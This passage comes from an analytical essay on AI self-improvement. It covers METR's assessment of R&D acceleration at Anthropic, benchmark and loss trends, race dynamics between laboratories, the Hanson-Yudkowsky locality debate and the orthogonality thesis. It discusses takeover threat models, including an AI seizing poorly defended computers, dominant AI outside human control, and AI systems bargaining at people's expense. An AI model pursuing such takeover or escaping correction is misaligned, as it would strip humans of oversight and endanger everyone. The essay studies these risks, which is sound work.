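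Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, because improving a model doesn't help engineers if it still can't write working code. An average over 16 points hides this. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, well over the threshold. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That suggests researchers now find the models far more useful, though the share can't keep growing at that rate, since even from 2%, another fiftyfold rise would take it to 100%.

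### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got a more direct look at the pace of research by placing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion, published on 5 November, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

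The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

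METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the 1.9 estimate, AI alone would speed up progress roughly 1.7 times. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press) that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no shortage of compute or data holding progress back. AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

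Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which are close to the information needed for the September calibration. METR took no payment for the work, though one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. The result surprised METR's own team, which counts in METR's favour. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

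In August, Anthropic gave a more modest public account, acknowledging a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 for the overall speed-up, and that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

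*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running page of comments, offers a good sceptical reading of the same trend in a later comment on METR's findings. The best ECI scores in the industry began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may just have got the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later.

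This explanation fits the public data about as well as METR's does, and it would also help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when all developers are included. METR may have seen evidence against it, since it had access to Anthropic's reinforcement-learning data. People without that access can test the two explanations against Anthropic's future scores, which should rise along a new, steeper straight line if the acceleration was a late gain from one technique, but keep curving upwards if it came from a strengthening loop.

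### Finishing tasks and choosing them

METR also tracks AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

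The doubling time depends a good deal on which tasks are used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the task collection in January, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models hadn't changed. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. The new figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is between 89 and 131 days, so it isn't a clear sign that growth in time horizons has sped up during 2026. Measuring long tasks is also expensive. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks in the January collection that would take a person eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest.

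OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished, unaided, 46% of the real research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of jobs writing the complex code that runs finished models.

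Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, but it doesn't double the speed of research. Even if such tasks filled a researcher's whole day and the agents' 46% took no time to assign or check, the remaining 54% would limit the speed-up to 1.85 times. Researchers also choose what to hand over, so the rate could rise because they have learned which tasks suit the agents, or stay flat because they have started handing over harder ones. An earlier OpenAI figure is even easier to misread. In September the company said its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, this counts how long agents run, not what they achieve.

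All these measures favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, because it needs a reliable score to learn from. Epoch AI found that acceleration on three measures of capability was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other skills may not have sped up as much. Much of AI research consists of deciding which experiments to run or whether a surprising result is real, and it can take months to find out if a decision was good.

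METR tried to test this kind of judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic got a more favourable result when it compared human and AI decisions about research. Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Models seem to be getting better at research judgement, but there is far less data on it than on coding.

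### The drop in OpenAI's loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss record. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him proposing loss as a common measure for comparing developers, even though publishing it shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

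*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that new models gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year on average before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

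If AI-written research had caused the whole change, it would be the clearest sign yet of a strong loop. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation and calls it the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of mostly human ideas and then used compute it already had for a few larger training runs. The timing fits this explanation well. AI may still have contributed, but if the explanation is right, the size of the drop can't be used to measure how much.

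Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

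Loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, has broken from its trend this year, but broader capability indexes have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation that METR researchers published on 5 December. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, so a model that predicts the next word better may not be better at long tasks to the same degree.

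### Whether the calibration still holds

None of these results overturns the September calibration. A doubled pace shows that AI research has become faster, but the calibration concerns whether the next gain in capability will add enough research effort to produce another gain as large. Anthropic's progress doesn't isolate that effect, because laboratories have kept adding staff and chips. The share of tasks that OpenAI's agents finish doesn't measure how much research progress follows.

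The new results make both sides of the comparison less reliable, though. The method behind the 15% compares growth in efficiency with growth in research effort, and it works only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues say they wouldn't expect it to hold if self-improvement took off. If Anthropic's pace really has doubled, the steady period may already be over. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the threshold, but a rapid increase in AI labour would raise it again, because some of the extra progress would then come from extra effort. The 9% is an average, and much of the measured speed-up came in the second half of the period, after October 2025, so the latest gains per point are probably higher than the earlier ones. It's reasonable to conclude that the loop is getting stronger, but no published figure shows that it has passed the threshold.

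### Naam's case against a runaway

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold than the figures of 9% and 15% suggest. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he calculates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away".

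If the threshold is 15% per index point, a loop five to ten times too weak would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3% per point. Over the 16 points in the September calculation, research effort would then have grown by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 instead of four. This assumption isn't extreme if experiments are the bottleneck.

Naam's most persuasive argument is that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and AI may have to keep getting better just to prevent a slowdown. The figures in the September calibration support his point about resources. For most of the recent past, tripling staff and experimental compute every year, a 27-fold increase over three years, produced roughly steady algorithmic progress. If growth in compute slows, much of AI's help might go towards making up the difference. Compute growth could slow for reasons outside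 the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Naam also argues that impressive benchmark results bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's findings five weeks later weakened the second point. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the acceleration is visible only when the data include the unreleased models that companies use internally, which Naam could not have seen. But a doubling is far short of runaway acceleration, and METR's result doesn't refute the argument about resources. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

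Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that it matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. He may be right about 2040, but how people get there depends heavily on whether the change takes one year or fourteen.

### How the forecasts moved in November

Forecasters once thought a large speed-up was unlikely. In August 2025, METR asked experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, whether the growth rate of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. By May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

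METR's report on Anthropic then prompted a round of revisions to AI timelines. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks two milestones: a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI", able to automate all white-collar work. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the group's timelines have "shrunk dramatically". Mowshowitz disagrees with the group, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

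Paul Christiano gave the starkest warnings. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Christiano's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano expects AI to advance extremely fast in the near future, "with potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months", and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since the first is about what could happen within a year and the second is about a high risk over three. Neither gives a date for superintelligence, which Patel now expects by 2030. Christiano had long expected a slow takeoff, so his alarm carries more weight than it would from someone who had always predicted a sudden one.

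Many of these revisions respond to the same partly redacted report, so they are not independent evidence for an explosion. Mowshowitz thinks some forecasters are overreacting and others are belatedly accepting what the companies had been saying for months. He wants plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. If nobody deliberately slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

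## When several agents improve at different speeds

If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, the consequences depend heavily on how fast others improve. An agent (an AI system, a company with its models, or a state) that improves quickly may gain no special power if its rivals improve just as quickly, and a much slower one could end up in charge if everyone else stood still. The growth equation describes one agent, but running it for two gives a first idea of when a small lead becomes a large one.

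### A 10% head start

Suppose two agents improve independently, each with capability A growing at the rate dA/dt = k·A^r. They have the same basic pace of improvement, k = 1, but one starts with capability 1.1 and the other with 1.

| Returns exponent | Time | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | elevenfold |
| r = 1 | 0.9 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 10% |
| r = 0.5 | 20 | 122.1 | 121 | about 1% |

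With r = 2, the 10% lead grows until the leader is eleven times as capable as the other agent at t = 0.9, and the leader's curve reaches infinity at t = 0.909. With r = 1, the lead stays at 10% forever. With r = 0.5, the lead has nearly vanished by t = 20, though both agents are then more than a hundred times as capable as they were at the start.

The absolute gap grows in all three cases, even the last, where it goes from 0.1 to about 1.1. But an agent at 122.1 probably can't do much to an agent at 121. For a small lead to become insurmountable, it must also grow in proportion, and in this equation that happens only if r is above 1. This is a problem for *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which argues that even a small lead would become insurmountable once AI does all the research. Its reasoning is that the pace would then depend only on how good the best available AI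 is at research, so any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time", and would grow ever faster.

In these examples, the follower trails the leader by a constant amount of time. It takes between 0.09 and 0.1 units of time to get from 1 to 1.1, depending on the exponent, and then repeats the leader's path exactly. The exponent has little effect on this delay, but it changes how much the leader can do during it. Ord argues that among real laboratories, self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put the chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at about 60%. If three years of progress took place in one, a rival four months behind would trail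 by a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

The r = 2 result is less extreme when improvement happens in rounds of fixed length. If each round adds A² to capability, as in the earlier example, the follower again reaches 1,806 after four rounds, while the leader goes from 1.1 to 2.31, 7.65, 66.1 and about 4,437. The lead is then still only about 2.5-fold. The next round would make it sixfold, so the follower eventually falls far behind, but it has had several rounds in which to notice and respond.

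A faster pace also matters more than a head start. Suppose r = 1 and two agents start level, but one has k = 1 and the other has k = 1.1. By the time the slower agent has improved a thousandfold, the faster one is twice as capable, and its lead keeps growing. If both improved at the same pace, a 10% head start would stay at 10%.

### Copying, trade and caution

The agents in these examples learn nothing from each other, but almost any two AI companies do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives several reasons why a very large lead is hard to get. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.) Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. A follower can also make use of the leader's models, for example by distillation, which is training its own model on the leader's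 outputs. It might also steal the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the leader can't prevent theft by very well-resourced attackers, a competitor may always be able to catch up, provided it has the skill to use and improve what it stole.

A little copying changes the result a lot. If the follower in the fixed-rounds example closes half the remaining gap after each round, the lead after four rounds is about 5% instead of 2.5-fold. If it closes only a tenth of the gap each time, the lead still grows, to about 1.7-fold. Leaks therefore keep the lead small only if they happen fast enough to offset its growth, and a leader that expects an explosion has a strong reason to stop them.

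Some advantages are also hard to copy. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic describes "compute multipliers", which make each unit of computing power go further. With a fourfold multiplier, the company can train the same model with 25 units instead of 100, or use the 100 units to train a model that would otherwise have needed 400. Multipliers stack, so a fourfold and a twofold one together give eightfold. Anthropic says the resulting advantage is hard to replicate and believes that Claude will eventually find multipliers by itself, at a growing rate. Anthropic has obvious reasons to describe its secrets as valuable and durable, but the passage clearly explains how one laboratory could pull away from others with the same chips.

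Trade also works against a runaway leader. If a laboratory needs chips, power and customers, some of its gains go to the firms it trades with, and those firms usually trade with its rivals too. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop is the fastest, the easiest for one company to keep to itself, and probably the first that AI will automate. A leader could therefore get far ahead before shared suppliers held it back, if improvements in software alone are enough.

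Spillovers also strengthen the loop for everyone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several developers at once. Each has a reproduction number, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next cycle, after allowing for research getting harder. As in Fermi's reactor, the threshold is 1. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, so neither can sustain an explosion alone, but each unit of improvement at one also produces 0.3 units at the other. One unit at the first laboratory then leads to 0.8 there and 0.3 at the second, 1.1 in total, and the cycle after that produces 1.21. A loop that looks too weak inside any single company could still sustain an explosion across the industry.

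Burtsev compares three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, secretive laboratories share little, the leader pulls ahead gradually, and about six years pass between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. In the second, competing blocs reach AGI soonest but then take about four and a half years to reach superintelligence. In the third, an open ecosystem with strong sharing takes about 2.8 years, even though its research effort is a third lower than that of the competing blocs. All the parameters are illustrative, so the results are not forecasts, and a different assumption about sharing could change the order. Still, it is plausible that openness could make a single winner less likely while bringing superintelligence sooner.

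A leader might also slow down on purpose. Because the time lag is constant, a laboratory three months ahead can stop for three months to test its systems before a rival catches up. This holds for any value of r, as long as the rival's pace doesn't change. A larger exponent only increases the capability the leader gives up during the pause. Copying may shorten the time available, and the leader often won't know how far ahead it is.

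### Hanson and Yudkowsky on locality

The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky was largely about how these forces balance. Hanson didn't object to the idea of very fast growth as such, but he doubted that one project could outrun the whole economy while everyone else stood by. In a comment preserved in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky called the issue "Local vs. Global Takeoff", which is still the best short name for it.

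Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until repeated rounds of improvement have brought its costs far below everyone else's, and then to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Sets of tools do sometimes improve one another quickly, but the gains usually run out, and by Hanson's count no more than three such episodes in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

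Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart ran a skilled team on that plan for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used any of them. If a head start in self-improving tools could ever let a small group take over, Engelbart's team was a good candidate. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

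Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. Leads grow when past wins make later wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks or when competitors need inputs from one another. He thought the long-run trend was reassuring. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every alternative on Earth, but the results of farming and industry were much less lopsided. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily.

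Yudkowsky agreed that all these conditions mattered and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A mouse makes an engineer a bit quicker but doesn't change the engineer's brain. An AI that improves its own thinking gets better at making further improvements, and if it can produce small insights itself, it doesn't have to wait for a community to supply them. Yudkowsky also expected less sharing. Engelbart had good reason to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but projects with different values, each hoping to be first to an enormous prize, would have less. An AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers might also then defend them against other AIs.

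Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human tool teams. Much of their disagreement is about whether a single project can supply for itself what the rest of the economy now supplies. Engelbart's failure is good evidence about teams of unimproved humans, but weaker evidence about a system that could copy its best researcher ten thousand times.

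In *Foom Update*, written when the most impressive AI systems were still mostly demonstrations, Hanson still thought foom was possible but unlikely. He wrote that the new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". The best of them also weren't much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against a future with one vastly superior system.

The first of those observations is now out of date. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code doesn't directly measure progress, but METR also attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Yudkowsky's recursivity can now be measured in AI development. A laboratory that uses unreleased models to build the next ones, and redacts an outside assessment to avoid helping competitors, also somewhat resembles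 UberTool.

Hanson's picture has held up better on locality so far, though. The improving agent is a large company that buys its chips, sells its products and employs many people, and it has rivals doing much the same. METR's findings suggest a smaller acceleration across all developers than at Anthropic alone, which could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals or only that its earlier scores were too low. The evidence so far doesn't rule out a later local takeoff, since leads could stay small while humans do the slowest parts of the work and widen once they no longer do.

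### One winner, a few or many

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one agent to get its way against all others combined. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a version that allows unilateral military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. Being the best at AI research is not enough to achieve this. The hardest test may be one that *Against racing to AGI* mentions, gaining a lead large and swift enough to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Rivals who saw such a lead coming would also have reason to act first, and according to the same paper, states would consider both sabotage and armed attack. The leader would therefore have to keep a large enough lead for long enough while others tried to stop it.

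If one agent did become dominant, humanity's position would depend on what that agent wanted. It might be an AI outside anyone's control, or a government or company that still controls its AI, in which case a few people would have power over everyone else. Yudkowsky objected when Hanson seemed to equate a dominant AI with an unfriendly one, since a mind more powerful than all others could still choose not to kill people or order them about. But nobody could correct such a mind if it chose otherwise.

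Fast copying or slow growth could instead leave several near-equals, none able to defeat the rest easily. They would have reason to bargain, and agreeing to share the gains would also make it matter less who came first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, suggest that AI could help with such bargains by conducting negotiations or verifying treaties. They also warn that tools for making commitments could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats. Humans would do reasonably well if they directed several of the parties, or if enough of the parties cared about them. If the parties were all AI systems with other goals, they could reach a stable agreement at people's expense, and having several of them would protect people only as far as people had something to offer or could disrupt the deal.

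The third possibility is many agents competing with no one in charge. Different competitors might survive in different niches, as Hanson noted of firms. People can lose influence in such a world without being attacked, if their part of the economy grows more slowly. Suppose AI-run businesses make up 1% of an economy and grow by 30% a year, while everything people run grows by 3%. In about twenty years, the two parts are equal. After forty, the human part is more than three times as large as at the start but makes up less than 1% of the whole. People might be richer than ever if they kept their property and the competitors respected it. But they would have very little say in whether that continued, and unlike in the first case, there would be no single ruler whose good intentions could protect them.

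These outcomes can also follow one another. Many competitors may shrink to a few, and a stable bargain may collapse if one party finds a faster way to improve. Agents that are roughly equal when they reach AGI therefore may not still be so at superintelligence, especially if r rises along the way.

### The slowest agents

People and their institutions are also in this contest, and they have the longest generation times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, describes a thought experiment in which the technological and political changes of the century after 1925 happen in ten years. At that pace, about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide on his response to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy,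 who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Faster technological progress causes trouble when people and institutions don't speed up with it. If everything sped up by the same factor, history would take the same course in less time. But for the people living through it, a tenfold acceleration of technology alone would be like being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while invention continued at its normal pace. Elections, court cases and the training of officials would fall behind in the same way. Good AI advisers could help, but a person would still have to understand the advice and decide whether to trust it.

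In March 2025 the paper estimated that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, 2.5-fold from more chips and tenfold from models becoming cheaper to run, while human research effort grew by about 4%. If the two were equal one year, then at these rates humans would supply about 4% of all research effort the next. Effort isn't the same as progress, for the reasons Naam gives, and a chip shortage could keep AI's growth below 25-fold. But even a much smaller difference in growth would make humans a minor input within a few years, unless they remained a bottleneck that AI couldn't get round.

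That slowness also offers some protection. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster improvement of models from faster change in society, which depends on deployment and adoption, and suggests that better capabilities won't remove the barriers to either as easily as people often assume. A hospital won't replace its systems every month just because new models come out that often. This argument is persuasive for AI that people choose to adopt, but less so for a model that a laboratory uses internally to build its successor, or for an AI that breaks into computers. A laboratory could get far ahead of the society around it before most people saw any effect.

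### Dangers that arrive before their remedies

Ord expects self-improvement to speed up work that creates risks more than work that reduces them, and cites Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt for this. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make a slightly different point, that when AI is advancing quickly, a small difference in timing can decide whether a dangerous capability or the protection against it comes first. The two points together make a stronger argument than either does alone.

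Suppose that at the present pace a new kind of cyberattack is ten months away and the defence against it is eight months away. If AI speeds up both tenfold, the defence still comes first. But if AI speeds up the attack research tenfold and the defence only twofold, because people have to install and test the defence on millions of machines, the attack arrives after one month and the defence after four. Speeding up both kinds of work has then made the world less safe, because the attack is possible for three months before the defence is ready.

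One reason to expect this sort of imbalance is that AI now helps most with work that a computer can score, and it is hard to score whether a model has the right goals. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* examines evidence that automated research will speed up capabilities, including dangerous ones, much more than alignment. The imbalance isn't inevitable, though. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want people to automate alignment research, forecasting and information security early, which they think could make some apparently impossible alignment problems solvable with enough compute. If they are right, the order in which capabilities and alignment advance depends partly on what laboratories and governments fund.

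A laboratory that takes longer over each round of improvement can fall far behind its competitors. For example, two laboratories might start with equally capable models that improve by 50% per round. One takes four weeks per round, and the other adds a fifth week to look for signs of misalignment. After a hundred weeks, the faster laboratory has completed 25 rounds and the slower one 20, so the faster one's model is about 7.6 times as capable. Even if the slower laboratory had started two rounds ahead, with a model more than twice as capable, the faster one would have caught up after forty weeks.

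This overstates the reward for haste, because some checking speeds up improvement. In Burtsev's model, an AI's research contributes nothing to the next system if it fails evaluation, and a laboratory that trains on bad code or false results will waste whole rounds. Companies have a commercial reason to catch that kind of error. They have much less reason to look for a flaw that leaves the model just as good at research but gives it goals that will matter only later. People worried about foom fear this flaw most, so competition can still favour carelessness where it does the most harm.

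States face the same pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival, since the advantage of being first could last for years or indefinitely. Clark reproduces a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains that anyone can speed a technology up alone, but if one developer holds back, others may fill the gap. Slowing the whole frontier would therefore take some form of agreement.

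Racers may also be overestimating how long a lead would last. Taking a 10% risk of disaster to win a permanent advantage is very different from taking it to win a three-month lead that a rival can copy or steal. If leads disappear as quickly as *Against racing to AGI* suggests, many racers are accepting that risk in the hope of a permanent advantage when they could win only a brief one. But a government that isn't sure how long its lead would last may race anyway, particularly if it believes that its rival has no such doubts.

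## What would make a foom random

A laboratory that skips its safety checks to stay ahead of a rival might start a foom whose goals nobody picked. The word "random" can refer to at least four different kinds of chance here, and people often switch from one to another when arguing about random fooms.

### Four lotteries

The widest pool a foom could draw from at random is all possible minds. Any argument that starts from what "most possible goals" would lead an AI to do depends on such a draw. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines one such argument, that agents with most possible final goals (goals pursued for their own sake) would tend to seek power if they were good at choosing means to their ends. But "most" has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to weight the goals. If every goal that takes up to twenty binary digits to describe counts equally, just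 over half of them need all twenty. If a goal's weight is instead divided by four for each extra digit, about half of the total weight falls on goals that are one digit long. The idea of a possible mind gives no reason to prefer either weighting. The paper suggests a suitably modest conclusion, that if most possible agents would pursue something, nobody should be extremely confident in advance that a new agent won't.

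Byrnes objects more bluntly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. When an imaginary optimist says that a random mind is unlikely to be ruthless, Byrnes replies that minds "don't just appear out of nowhere". He is right, and his reply counts equally against pessimists who argue from the number of possible bad goals.

For AI built on Earth, the relevant sense of "random" is a draw from the minds that current training tends to produce. Claims that today's methods lead to alien or ruthless goals depend on this sense, and it's the only one of the four we can learn much about from experiments on real models. The draw is random only in that developers can't reliably choose or predict the result, much as a breeder who selects wheat for height may also get weak stems.

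A foom might also begin with an unknown evolved species somewhere else. This case matters when comparing what humanity would do with the universe to what somebody else might do. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares discuss it in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, through two birds whose species evolved to care that a nest holds a prime number of stones. One bird thinks love and friendship could arise in quite a few evolved species, but is less hopeful about a machine that such a species might build by accident. An alien foom could therefore carry the aliens' own goals or goals as foreign to them as to us. Only the second is random in the sense used here, because in the first somebody chose the goals.

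The last element of chance is which human group reaches a foom first. This is what worries people who fear that the wrong company or government will win the race. However unlucky the result, the winners would have chosen the AI's goals, so the foom wouldn't be random unless they also lost control of those goals.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for it with the example of someone who badly needs money and works out how to make huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes. That person wouldn't stop on realising that cubes are boring. A mind in which the same calculations drove action directly, without a need for money, would be just as good at making cubes. It could also get full marks in an ethics exam, because knowing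 which action is best doesn't require caring about it.

The orthogonality thesis is a good answer to anyone who expects a superintelligence to see that its goal is silly and adopt a better one, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence with a silly goal is likely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that the thesis has no bearing on which goals are easy to instil. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis* likewise notes that possible designs include nice AIs as well as ones that make paperclips. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that advocates of AI safety often go from saying that unfriendly AI is possible to saying that it is likely, or even certain. Showing that it is likely takes a separate premise about how people make AI.

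*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis fails in practice. In living things, intelligence is never separate from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic. The premise is plausible for animals, but it describes only one way of making minds. A chess program plays better than any human without having needs, although its abilities are much narrower than an animal's. And even if intelligence always comes with some values, those values need not leave room for people.

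### The goals that training gives

Byrnes thinks the character of future AI depends on whether its abilities come mainly from pretraining, which teaches a model to imitate human writing, or from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

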